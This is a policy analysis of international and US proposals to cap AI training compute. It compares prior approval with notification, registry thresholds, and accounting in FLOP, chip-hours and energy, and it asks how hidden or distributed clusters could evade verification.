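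Three further bills were before Congress or in draft by early December 2026. Judging by the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), none would require developers to get permission before each training run.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to his news release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would create a licensing system for advanced models, and developers would need approval before releasing one. The review would cover the finished model but not its training, and independent organisations would do the testing.

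Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would also let the government block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards. Trahan introduced it in the House on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and has since revised it. The July version counted a company as a frontier developer once it started training a model above 10²⁶ operations, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). It would also have created a public federal registry of the larger developers and their owners, described in the blog post *Congress moves at tech pace*. An inspector could have used the registry to find out whom to ask about a training run, but not where the run was happening.

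The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three members of the House, goes furthest towards regulating training. Government evaluators inside AI companies would test models before release or even internal use. CAISI could also require developers to set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on the inputs to development. Because computation is an obvious input, CAISI could presumably use this power to impose something like a domestic training cap. Hashim and colleagues note that most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to take effect, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately.

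In a June 2026 executive order, the White House asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). Participation is voluntary, and the order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). The administration finalised the testing framework in August but had not published it by September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

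By October, Conner (2026) was calling the arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, and Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect make it official. A company that depends on the government's goodwill may well treat a request to wait as an order. Similarly, a state that only had to give notice of a run under a treaty might still hold it back if a powerful member objected, and a small state would be more likely to do so than a large one.

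At least one American state has tried to restrict AI development itself. Florida sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI paused training of its most capable models that month, but as part of a voluntary pledge.

### Whether operators should have to wait

Delay is the most obvious drawback of prior approval. On the 1,000-chip cluster, a run at MIRI's reporting threshold takes seven hours, so a 30-day review would last about a hundred times as long. A run near the cap takes about 29 days, so the review would roughly double the time from filing to finished model.

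The chips need not stand idle, however. They can serve customers, do small runs that need no report or work on an approved run, and an operator that plans ahead can file several reports at once. The delay mostly hurts the people waiting for a result. It would slow a researcher who wants to try an idea, see what went wrong and try again much more than a company that trains one large model a year. The body could reduce this delay by approving a series of similar runs together.

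Lifland (2026) warns in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that if a regulator delays training runs while research continues, unused software improvements will build up into a "software overhang". Progress may then come in a burst once the regulator approves the runs, and someone may steal the improvements before that happens.

How much this matters depends on the length of the delay. MIRI cites a threefold yearly fall in required computation, which is about 9% in 30 days. A one-month review would hardly create a burst, but after a year of extensions, the eventual run would be equivalent to one using three times as much computation with the old methods. Negotiators would have good reason to limit the extensions in an agreement without MIRI's restrictions on research.

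Leaks are a more serious objection to prior approval than to notification, because reviewers deciding whether to permit a run see the developer's plans before the developer has gained anything from them. A competitor who obtained the plans could start at the same time as the developer. The safeguards that Scher and colleagues propose, such as reading on site, make it hard to copy a dataset but don't stop an inspector from remembering a good idea. In the coalition text, one of the inspectors always represents a rival government.

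A notice can contain much less if the agreement limits only computation. The body could leave the code at the site and ask to see it only if the figures were inconsistent.

The number of reviewers needed depends heavily on the reporting threshold. The Commerce Department expected its 2024 proposal, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, to cover no more than 15 companies. At MIRI's threshold of 10²², the 1,000-chip cluster alone could generate around a hundred reports a month. If each report took one reviewer a week, which is an assumed but not excessive figure, that cluster would need more than twenty full-time reviewers. Under the coalition text, both governments would also need inspectors at every site that does such runs.

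Scher and colleagues would make inspectors' travel easier by letting the technical body require states to consolidate their chips into fewer facilities. They suggest that inspectors should be able to reach each cluster from an international airport within 12 hours. These measures wouldn't reduce the work of reading reports. Under notification, the body could examine a random sample of reports and any that looked odd, and operators wouldn't know in advance which it would choose. Under prior approval, it would have to decide on every one, even if most decisions became a formality.

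Even a large staff could not judge a model's capabilities before the model exists. This is a strong reason for the American bills to apply at release, when evaluators have a model to test. But before release, a developer can use a dangerous model internally, and a thief can copy it. Scher and colleagues add that once such a model exists, governments have to control inference as well as training, which requires more invasive measures.

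A government could act both before training and before release. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes risk assessments before frontier training runs as the first phase of domestic regulation and a release gate as the fourth.

Enforcing a cap requires a simpler judgement. A reviewer can multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens by six and see within minutes whether the plan stays below the limit. But the reviewer can't tell whether the operator will follow the plan. An operator that meant to cheat would file a modest plan and then exceed it, or not file at all, and even a careful review of the paperwork would catch neither. Lifland makes the related point that requiring approval for training runs only works if there is no unverified computing capacity on which to do them.

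If an agreement limits only computation, a short notice period and a check of the total computation actually used would probably achieve most of what prior approval could. The case for prior approval is stronger if the agreement also restricts purposes or techniques, because a reviewer can recognise a forbidden technique in the code before anyone trains a model with it.

Finally, developers don't always know how long a run will last. They extend runs that are going well and abandon others, and a small experiment may turn into the main project. MIRI's reporting duty applies before a run starts, so if a run unexpectedly grows past 10²² FLOP, the report is already late when the developer learns it was required. The EU's rule handles this better because a developer can also notify the Commission after it learns that a model will reach the threshold.

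A treaty could solve much of this problem by having the operator declare a ceiling instead of a forecast. A dense model with 10 billion parameters reaches 10²⁴ FLOP after about 16.7 trillion training tokens, and the training software can count tokens and stop there. To continue past a lower declared ceiling, the operator would file an amendment and, under prior approval, wait again. Reinforcement learning is harder to plan because the model's attempts at a task vary in length, but the operator can still keep a running total of the computation and stop at the declared figure.

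## Calculation: what declared capacity alone can limit

Run reports take up reviewers' time and expose developers' secrets, so negotiators may ask whether a registry could enforce a training cap with nothing but a list of clusters and their sizes. Arithmetic settles most of this. Rearranged, the hardware formula gives the time a cluster needs to reach the cap:

time = cap ÷ (chips × peak rate × utilisation)

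With MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, the answer is years for a group of 16 chips and hours for the largest clusters.

### The line at 16 chips

MIRI's agreement requires registration only for clusters above 16 H100-equivalents. In notes on this cutoff, published by If Anyone Builds It, MIRI assumes that the chips achieve 50% utilisation and calculate with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 handles twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Sixteen H100s would then perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, reaching the reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and the cap in two years. MIRI calls these assumptions realistic but optimistic. With 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, the same chips would take 18 days to reach the threshold and five years to reach the cap.

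MIRI therefore accepts that people with unregistered chips could carry out some training runs that they ought to report, but thinks it would be impractical for them to exceed the cap. If a cluster is too small to require registration, its size is the only limit on what it can train.

This works less well for post-training, which MIRI proposes limiting to 10²³ FLOP. On the same assumptions, 16 chips would pass that limit in 73 days, which few developers would find impractically long.

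A two-year training run may also deter fewer people under a treaty than it would today. Developers now avoid very long runs because a rival who starts later, with better chips, better algorithms and more money, will overtake them. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates that the longest worthwhile run is about four and a half months at current rates of progress. The more an agreement slows progress, the more worthwhile a long run becomes for a cheat. If an agreement like MIRI's slowed all three kinds of progress, the limit would rise to about two years, almost exactly the time 16 chips need to reach the cap.

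If algorithms instead keep improving threefold each year, the rate MIRI cites, Scher and colleagues think the threshold would have to fall just as fast. A threshold of sixteen chips would drop to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years. Eventually it would cover ordinary consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try.

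MIRI could have set a lower threshold, but small clusters are hard to find. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in mid-2025, and very few individuals own that many, so nobody is likely to cross the threshold by accident. MIRI acknowledges that the threshold might have to drop to eight chips, which would double all the times above.

### A cluster of 100,000 chips

At the other end of the scale, 100,000 H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation perform about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. They reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours and about 1.25 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year.

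One run at MIRI's cap would occupy this cluster for 0.08% of a year. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's law, would occupy it for 8%. The table repeats the calculation for smaller clusters, assuming 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation throughout.

| H100-equivalents | Work in a year (FLOP) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Run of 10²⁴ as a share of the year's work | Run of 10²⁶ as a share of the year's work |
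| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 2 × 10²³ | 5 years | 500% | 50,000% |
| 1,000 | 1.25 × 10²⁵ | 29 days | 8% | 800% |
| 10,000 | 1.25 × 10²⁶ | 2.9 days | 0.8% | 80% |
| 100,000 | 1.25 × 10²⁷ | 7 hours | 0.08% | 8% |

Where the share is above 100%, the cluster is too small to finish the run within a year, so it can't exceed the cap in that time. The share falls to 100% at 80 chips for a cap of 10²⁴ and at 8,000 chips for a cap of 10²⁶. Under MIRI's faster assumptions, the figures are 32 and 3,200 chips.

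Above those sizes, declared capacity only supplies the total for compute accounting and doesn't prevent a violation by itself. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the argument an operator would have to make, which is that too few chip-hours remain for a violation after inspectors have verified the declared work.

That argument is harder to make when the cap is lower. The 100,000-chip cluster has 876 million chip-hours in a year, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 700,000 of them. An operator who accounted for 99.9% of the year's chip-hours would still have enough left for one prohibited run. With a cap of 10²⁶, a prohibited run takes 70 million chip-hours, so the operator could rule one out by accounting for a little over 92%.

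Ordinary breakdowns could account for the smaller gap. According to Rahman, Meta recorded 419 hardware failures in 54 days while training a Llama model on 16,384 H100s, or about one for every 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, the larger cluster would have around 17,500 failures a year. If each failure took one chip out of service for 40 hours, repairs would use up as many chip-hours as a training run at MIRI's cap. Inspectors could not tell from the total whether the missing hours went to repairs or training, so they would need to see the repair records.

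Accounting in FLOP would be even worse, because each percentage point of utilisation on this cluster equals about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year, enough for some 30 training runs at the cap. No operator could estimate average utilisation over a year precisely enough to rule out one such run.

### Switching chips off

An agreement could make capacity limit training again by reducing it. If operators gather their chips in declared facilities, inspectors can confirm that chips judged unsafe to use have no power, as the notes on *If Anyone Builds It* point out. Large differences in the number of powered chips would be easy to see from outside. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, so 100,000 would need about 120 megawatts.

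Switching chips off also stops them from doing permitted work. To keep the 100,000-chip cluster from doing 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, its operator could leave only 80 chips running. With a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, it could leave 8,000 running but would still have to switch off the other 92%. Hardly any operator would accept this for a working data centre, though it may suit surplus chips, or sites where inspectors can't check the work at all.

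An operator could also try to understate its capacity by listing chips as broken or retired. Scher and colleagues would prevent this by counting all such chips as working until the coalition's technical body certifies their destruction. Operators couldn't resell parts from these chips without permission.

Chips that are switched off can be switched back on. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this weakness applies to their whole agreement, because it does not require states to destroy existing chips. A country that abandoned the limits might be able to build a dangerous model quickly, leaving others little time to respond. If states had dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues chose not to require this so that people could keep using existing models.

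### Pods with slow outside links

A less drastic method leaves the chips running but makes it hard for them to train together. To train a large model, developers give each of many groups of chips a copy of the model and different text to work on. After each step, the groups must exchange corrections to the model's parameters. During inference, the copies don't need to communicate with one another, and each only takes in a user's words and sends back an answer, which is far less data. If a site divides its chips into small pods, with fast links inside each pod and very slow links to everything else, the pods can serve customers but can't share a training run efficiently.

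Scher and Thiergart work out an example with 128 H100s per pod, using published figures for Llama 3.1 405B. In ordinary training, each pod would have to send about 131 gigabytes per second and receive the same amount. For inference it needs at most about 85 kilobytes per second, roughly 1.5 million times less. Researchers have found ways to train with less communication, so they assume that a cheat could cut the training traffic by a factor of 10,000, to 13 megabytes per second, which is still about 150 times what inference needs. They suggest a limit of 1 megabit per second (125 kilobytes) in each direction, which would slow this low-communication training run about a hundredfold. They offer the limit as an illustration and call the factor of 10,000 a large source of error.

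Hardware tests have since supported the basic difference between training and inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, connected two servers, each with two NVIDIA A100 chips, and measured the traffic between them. Training produced 2 to 3 gigabytes per second, and text inference produced about 10 kilobytes per second. A training run that exchanged about a hundredth as much data in total still stood out clearly. Sarbakysh and Moskvin think engineers could install the software monitor in a couple of person-weeks, and the method reveals very little about a company's models.

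However, Sarbakysh and Moskvin used only four chips running small models, a much smaller setup than a commercial data centre, and did not test the experimental work that takes up much of developers' computing time. Their monitor also ran on the operator's own machines, so they describe it as trivially easy to fake. A version for rival states would need limits built into the network equipment, with cameras and inspections to check that nobody had added another connection.

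A limit of 1 megabit per second would hinder permitted work. Loading the Llama model onto a pod would take about 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart would let the operator switch to a fast link occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. Generating images also needs more traffic than generating text. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's tests, image generation peaked at about 700 kilobytes per second, more than five times Scher and Thiergart's limit. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a company's design brief, allows 1 gigabit per second for each pod, partly to leave room for images. That limit is a thousand times higher, and raising the limit speeds up prohibited training in proportion.

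Lucid's design would also limit pods to inference, so a model that searches the web or runs code would have to use machines outside the pod to do so. Lucid expects modest changes for companies that mainly generate or classify text, but much more disruption for researchers who debug interactively, write their own low-level code or fine-tune models. A site doing permitted training on many chips would need to keep some of them outside the pods, and inspectors would have to account for those chips in another way.

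In return, Lucid estimates that training a model ten times larger than today's largest would take at least 350 times as many chip-hours under its design as on an unrestricted cluster, and probably 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. The company had an AI model produce the analysis. Nobody has yet built the design or attacked it in tests, and by the same analysis the multiple could fall to about 25 if one of the safeguards failed. The estimates cover only models too large for a single pod. Lucid leaves smaller models, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning within a pod to other methods.

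That exclusion is serious for a low cap. One of Scher and Thiergart's pods, with 128 H100s at 40% utilisation, would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 228 days. One of Lucid's pods, a rack of 72 newer and faster chips, would need only about 40 days with 8-bit numbers. Neither would have to exchange data with another pod. A hundredfold slowdown would also not be enough to protect MIRI's cap on a large site, because 100,000 chips that could reach the cap in seven hours would still reach it in 29 days.

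Pods can restore a size limit on a big site if the cap is high. With a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, the same hundredfold slowdown would stretch a 29-day run to eight years, and a single pod of 128 H100s would need about 62 years. Under MIRI's cap, pods would have to contain fewer than 80 H100s each, which would reduce efficiency somewhat, and the links between them would still have to slow a shared run by far more than a hundredfold.

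Further progress in training with little communication could weaken the limits, whatever the cap. Sarbakysh and Moskvin add that reinforcement learning may not show the same contrast, because so much of it is inference. An operator, or a state that leaves the agreement, can also reverse the arrangement by changing the network equipment. Scher and Thiergart consider this flexibility both an advantage and a weakness.

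### Chips outside the registry

All these calculations assume that the list of clusters is complete. Accounting for every chip-hour at declared sites would not show whether a state had others. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists separate checks for hidden clusters, including inspections of suspect sites, satellite and infrared images, and records from companies that supply data centres. Inspectors could also compare a building with its plans to rule out hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear facilities.

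Such searches work better for larger sites. MIRI thinks that sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 probably are too. It says the picture is unclear at 1,000 chips and that the search may become quite difficult below 100. A cluster needs at least 8,000 H100s to reach a cap of 10²⁶ in a year, which is close to the range where MIRI expects intelligence services to succeed. To reach a cap of 10²⁴ it needs only 80, which puts it in the range where MIRI thinks the search may become quite difficult. A low cap therefore makes a registry harder to complete as well as harder to audit.

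Scher and Thiergart are less optimistic about finding sites. They think a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 chips if it already had the chips. The cluster would use 6 megawatts, about as much as 5,500 American homes, and around 500 data centres worldwide already have more than 10 megawatts of capacity. Most of the industry's power goes to work other than AI, so a search for data centres would also turn up many irrelevant sites, some of them holding government secrets. At 40% utilisation, 5,000 H100s would reach MIRI's cap in under six days.

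They would rather track chips from the factory onwards, since fewer than 20 plants make them, but this would not cover chips already sold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that manufacturers have produced 20.2 million AI chips, of which 15.7 million can be traced to the company that owns them. Investigators could probably trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million unaccounted for. This is a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster, but it is not evidence that one exists. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal, but nobody can rule one out with full confidence.

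The two-year calculation for 16 H100s assumes that each group below the registration line works alone, so it doesn't account for small groups that train a model together. MIRI's agreement already covered chips "networked to perform workloads together", wherever they were, and any group connected at more than 25 gigabits per second. In MIRI's post *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (April 2026), a researcher concedes that a ban on linking small groups isn't necessarily enforceable. MIRI had expected ordinary internet connections to be too slow for serious training, but a study of distributed training, in which separate sites work on one model, indicated otherwise.

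MIRI responded by changing its definition of a covered cluster. The old definition was based only on computing speed. But chips of similar speed can have very different amounts of memory, which affects how large a model a small site can train. The new definition also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. A typical server with eight H100s has half that and stays outside the registry. Owners of some newer chips would have to register with fewer of them. NVIDIA's GH200 has up to 144 gigabytes, so nine could exceed the threshold.

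According to the April post, the amendment nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered hardware, and the training would need five times as many sites. Rahman's May paper estimates a cost increase of roughly 50% for a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, still with about five times as many sites. Both estimates rest on a simulator that extrapolates from much smaller experiments, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

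Rahman's paper describes training through this loophole as more expensive and easier to discover, but still possible, so the post goes too far when it says the change closes the loophole. MIRI's own summary of the paper says small unregistered sites could together pass every existing or proposed training threshold, including 10²⁶ FLOP with less than $4 billion of hardware. Rahman's estimate for MIRI's cap before the amendment was only $1.6 million.

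MIRI relies on other measures to catch what the definition misses. States would find and track most existing chips when the agreement began, leaving few for anyone to hide. Inspectors could visit suspect sites at short notice, and evidence from one site might expose the rest. The agreement would also protect and reward whistleblowers. MIRI argues that an illegal network would need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, and that someone would reveal it.

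This argument is persuasive for a very large model, but a run just over 10²⁴ FLOP would need far fewer sites and technicians. Rahman also rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against private groups but weak against states, whose employees may have nobody they can safely tell. That weakness matters because MIRI's agreement is aimed at states as much as companies.

"Loose" chips, which don't belong to any covered cluster, could also end up in a new cluster. MIRI asks states only for reasonable efforts to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent. It considered requiring registration of every such chip and sale, but doesn't expect many loose chips to remain unaccounted for once states have catalogued their clusters. It also considered registering clusters in stages, with those above 100,000 chips in the first ten days and those above 10,000 in the next thirty. This would give intelligence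 services more time to prepare for the difficult searches, but also give states more time to hide chips.

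## Counting a run in FLOP, chip-hours or energy

A per-run report has to give the size of the run in some unit. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals. Four set numerical thresholds, and all four limit a training run in FLOP, at values from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. But a verifier can't count operations directly at a data centre. The operator's scheduling software records chip-hours and an electricity meter records energy, so a verifier will probably start from one of these and convert it to FLOP.

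The ideal unit is close to what the cap is meant to limit, easy to measure, hard to misstate and comparable across chips. None of FLOP, chip-hours or energy does well on all four criteria.

| Test | FLOP | Chip-hours | Energy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closeness to what the cap limits | Closest, though a loose guide to capability after pre-training | Indirect, because it depends on the chip and on utilisation | Most indirect, because it also depends on number format and cooling |
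| Ease of measurement | Needs a calculation from the model's details or from utilisation | Easy, since operators already keep the records | Easy for a building, hard for one run |
| Ease of misstatement | Easy if nobody checks the inputs | Hard for a cluster's total, easier for the split between runs | Hard with a trusted meter, but one reading fits many amounts of computation |
| Comparability across chips | Good, once the agreement has a rule on number formats | Poor without conversion | Poor, since newer chips do more work per kilowatt-hour |

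### One run in three units

An H100 at 40% utilisation performs about 1.43 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so a run at MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours.

The run's energy use depends on how much power each chip draws, plus its share of the power for the server, storage and cooling. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré, 2026) gives measurements for the H100 section of Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, which used 10,299 megawatt-hours a year, including storage and cooling, and delivered about 11.39 million chip-hours. That is 0.9 kilowatt-hours per chip-hour, so the run would use about 0.63 gigawatt-hours (GWh).

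Planning figures for power tend to be higher than measured ones. Scher and Thiergart's figure of 6 megawatts for 5,000 H100s equals 1.2 kilowatts per chip, or 0.84 GWh for the run. A cautious 1.4 kilowatts per chip would give about 1 GWh. The table uses the measured figure and shows how the conversions change with number format, utilisation and chip.

| Chip and number format | Utilisation | Chip-hours for 10²⁴ FLOP | Energy |
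| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100, 16-bit | 40% | 700,000 | 0.63 GWh |
| H100, 8-bit | 40% | 350,000 | 0.32 GWh |
| H100, 16-bit | 20% | 1.4 million | Up to 1.3 GWh |
| A100, 16-bit | 40% | 2.2 million | 1.2 GWh |

The second row assumes that the chip draws the same power in both formats, so halving the chip-hours also halves the energy. In the third row, the chips may draw somewhat less power than usual because they spend more time waiting. The A100 is from NVIDIA's previous generation of chips and has a peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits. Its energy figure assumes that power use scales with the chips' ratings, which are 400 watts for the A100 and 700 watts for the newer chip.

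Developers rarely publish all three numbers for a real run. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on a Swiss open model, reports 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP, around 6 million chip-hours and about 5 GWh for a version with 70 billion parameters. Scaled down to 10²⁴ FLOP, those figures come to 890,000 chip-hours and 0.74 GWh, reasonably close to the first row.

However, the last two numbers describe different things. The 6 million chip-hours exclude failures, downtime and other overheads. The 5 GWh is an estimate for repeating the run on a working system, using 4,096 chips for 90 days at an assumed 560 watts each. That is 8.8 million chip-hours. At the same wattage, 6 million chip-hours would use only 3.4 GWh. An inspector comparing the two figures would therefore find the reported energy nearly 50% higher than the chip-hours imply, even though the developers had no reason to mislead anyone.

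### Which operations count

FLOP can mean the operations that a model's training requires or the operations that the chips execute. The usual formula, six operations per parameter per token, estimates the operations required. The chips often execute more. For example, training software can save memory by discarding intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculating them during the backward pass. Recalculating all of them adds a second forward pass, which raises the total from six operations per parameter per token to eight. A perfect counter inside the chips would then record 1.33 × 10²⁴ operations for a run that the formula estimates at 10²⁴.

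Counting operations also requires a rule for number formats. MIRI's web text counts either the operations in the format used or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. An 8-bit operation therefore counts as one, even though it is less work than a 16-bit operation, so developers can't lower their count by switching to formats below 16 bits. If a 32-bit operation is equivalent to two 16-bit operations, it counts as two.

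The European Union counts every operation as one, whatever its number format. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, explains that this is because changing the format makes only a marginal difference to the capability of models trained with the same number of operations. A cap in chip-hours, unlike one in operations, would let a developer do about twice as much training by moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers.

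The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain the most detailed official rules on what to include. For models near the Act's upper threshold, a developer should generally count all computation that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. The guidelines then settle several doubtful cases:

| Counted | Not counted |
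| --- | --- |
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Evaluations and safety tests that don't improve the model |
| Generating synthetic (machine-made) training data that isn't public, including samples thrown away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training any models whose parameters the developer merges into the final one | Training a "parent" model whose outputs teach the new one, or a reward model that scores its attempts |
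| | Failed experiments that only taught the researchers something |
| | Recalculating intermediate results to save memory |

The rule on synthetic data can determine most of the total. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters generates the 2 trillion tokens used to train a 10-billion-parameter model. Generating the tokens takes 4 × 10²³ FLOP, at two operations per parameter per token, while the training takes 1.2 × 10²³. If the developer discards half of the larger model's output, the model has to generate twice as many tokens, which takes 8 × 10²³ FLOP. Almost all of this computation is inference and may have been done months earlier at another site, so an inspector who watched only the training run would miss it.

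Erben and colleagues would exclude most of the compute used to generate synthetic data. They argue that reusable data can train many models, and that a company that makes its own data shouldn't face a higher count than one that buys it. They acknowledge that the Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation as something to count. For a cap between rival states, the Commission's rule covers more of the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, but the rule Erben and colleagues propose is much easier to check.

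Excluding failed experiments makes sense when judging a finished model, but a registry has to account for every chip, including those used for the failures. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports about 2 million chip-hours for the main training stages, while the whole project had an allocation of 9 million. The remainder includes post-training, tests and experiments, as well as some main stages missing from that count. A registry would need entries for all this work even if little of it counted towards a cap.

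The European Commission accepts estimates made with either the hardware formula or the model formula. It expects the estimate to be accurate to within 30% and the assumptions to be recorded. In one worked example from its guidelines, training a language model took 370,000 H100 chip-hours. The Commission assumes 50% utilisation, which gives 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, and assuming 25% would halve that figure.

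A margin of 30% is generous for a prohibition. A run reported at 8 × 10²³ FLOP could have used 1.04 × 10²⁴, over MIRI's cap, without breaking the accuracy rule. To be sure that runs stay under the cap, a treaty with this margin would have to limit reported compute to about 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP.

Unusual model designs can also complicate FLOP counts. In models with 1-bit parameters, most multiplications become simple additions, and Erben and colleagues suggest replacing the factor of six with about 0.16 for these models. They base that number on the energy the operations use, so the adjustment reflects energy savings, expressed in FLOP. Under such a rule, a developer could train on nearly 40 times as many tokens before reaching the cap. MIRI's wording doesn't allow this adjustment, because each operation still counts individually.

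Hardware may eventually do some of the counting. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes logs based on counters in the chips, scans of the code they execute, or estimates from power use. The logs would also have to record data entering the cluster, since it could contain the results of earlier computation. An accurate count would still not show whether several declared runs were parts of a single run.

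Even an exact FLOP total is only a loose measure of a model's capabilities, which are what concern the drafters. Erben and colleagues describe a preference-tuning step for Tülu, an open model with 405 billion parameters, that used about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, compared with 4 × 10²⁵ for the original training. The step raised the model's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. FLOP is a better guide to the effect of pre-training than to the effect of later steps, which use less compute. Chip-hours and energy have the same weakness and also require further conversions.

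### Chip-hours and utilisation

Operators already record chip-hours to schedule jobs and bill customers, and the total is hard to exaggerate or hide once inspectors have counted the chips.

However, some chips do more computation in an hour than others. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, but few of the chips now on sale are H100s. By January 2026, the H100 brought in less than a tenth of NVIDIA's AI revenue and the newer B300 more than half, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

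The simplest way to convert hours between chip types is to multiply by the ratio of their peak rates. An A100 has 0.32 times the 16-bit rate of an H100, so 2.2 million A100-hours equal about 700,000 H100-hours. But the ratio depends on the number format. An H100 using 8-bit floating-point numbers, which the A100 doesn't support, is more than six times as fast as an A100 using 16-bit ones. So operators should report hours by chip type and show how they converted them. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies do both in public disclosures.

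Even after conversion, the verifier needs to know the chips' utilisation. *EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) includes the calculation made for the EU's rules. The Italian model took about 250,000 A100-hours. At 40% utilisation, that would be 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, but the declared total is 5.7 × 10²² FLOP. Utilisation averaged 21% in the main pre-training, 14% while the model learned to handle long texts, 8% in a later refinement stage and less than 10% in post-training.

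Chip utilisation varies so much that a single figure for the whole project would be misleading. During post-training, chips wait while the model generates text or the software synchronises copies of the model. At 8% utilisation, reaching MIRI's post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP would take 350,000 H100-hours, five times as many as at 40%. A limit in chip-hours would therefore be much stricter for inefficient work than for efficient work, with no obvious benefit to safety.

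Lucie, the French model that Léobet and colleagues studied, is a more extreme case. They report 574,564 H100-hours and about 2.3 trillion training tokens for 7 billion parameters. The model formula gives 9.7 × 10²² FLOP. The hardware formula, at 40% utilisation, gives 8.2 × 10²³, more than eight times as much. If both published figures are right, actual utilisation was about 5%. Perhaps the software was slow, or the hours include failed work. These figures alone would not distinguish this public research project from an operator hiding most of its computation.

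Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both estimates so that a regulator can compare them. Across 23 models, the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The researchers consider a factor of two normal and suggest treating a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. That threshold may be enough to find gross errors, but a cap with a tenfold tolerance would be close to useless.

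Comparing the hardware estimate with the model estimate is an independent check only if the verifier can establish utilisation without relying on the operator's figure, for instance by re-running part of the work. Developers usually calculate utilisation from the tokens processed per second and the operations each token requires. If the operator supplies that percentage, the hardware estimate already includes the model estimate, and the two will agree whether or not the underlying figures are true. A verifier who cannot establish utilisation independently can still set a range. At the 20% to 60% utilisation that Erben and colleagues consider typical for language models, 10²⁴ FLOP takes between 470,000 and 1.4 million H100-hours.

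### What a power meter can rule out

The main advantage of measuring energy is that the verifier can own the meter on the power supply. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators infer hours of chip use from energy and compare them with the developer's report. Most published energy figures wouldn't help with this check, because developers calculate them from chip-hours. Both Apertus reports, for example, multiply chip-hours by an assumed 560 watts, so their energy figures add no independent evidence. Analysts also convert in the other direction. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* estimates OpenAI's computing capacity from its megawatts, using the power of common servers and NVIDIA's sales mix. Such estimates are hardly good enough to prove a violation, though they are adequate for following an industry.

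Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, asked how much a real, trusted meter could prove against an operator who was trying to cheat. (Using power to recognise whether a chip is training at all is a separate problem.) They start from a simple relation:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

The meter measures only total energy, which is the number of operations times the energy per operation, plus overhead such as idle power and cooling. Energy per operation varies with the number format, the data, where the chip stores the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. On an A100, Kimpson and colleagues found that changing the format altered the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5, and changing the data altered it by a factor of 1.9. Overall, it ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a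 joule). A reading of one kilowatt-hour could therefore correspond to anywhere between about 2 × 10¹⁷ and 4.6 × 10¹⁸ operations.

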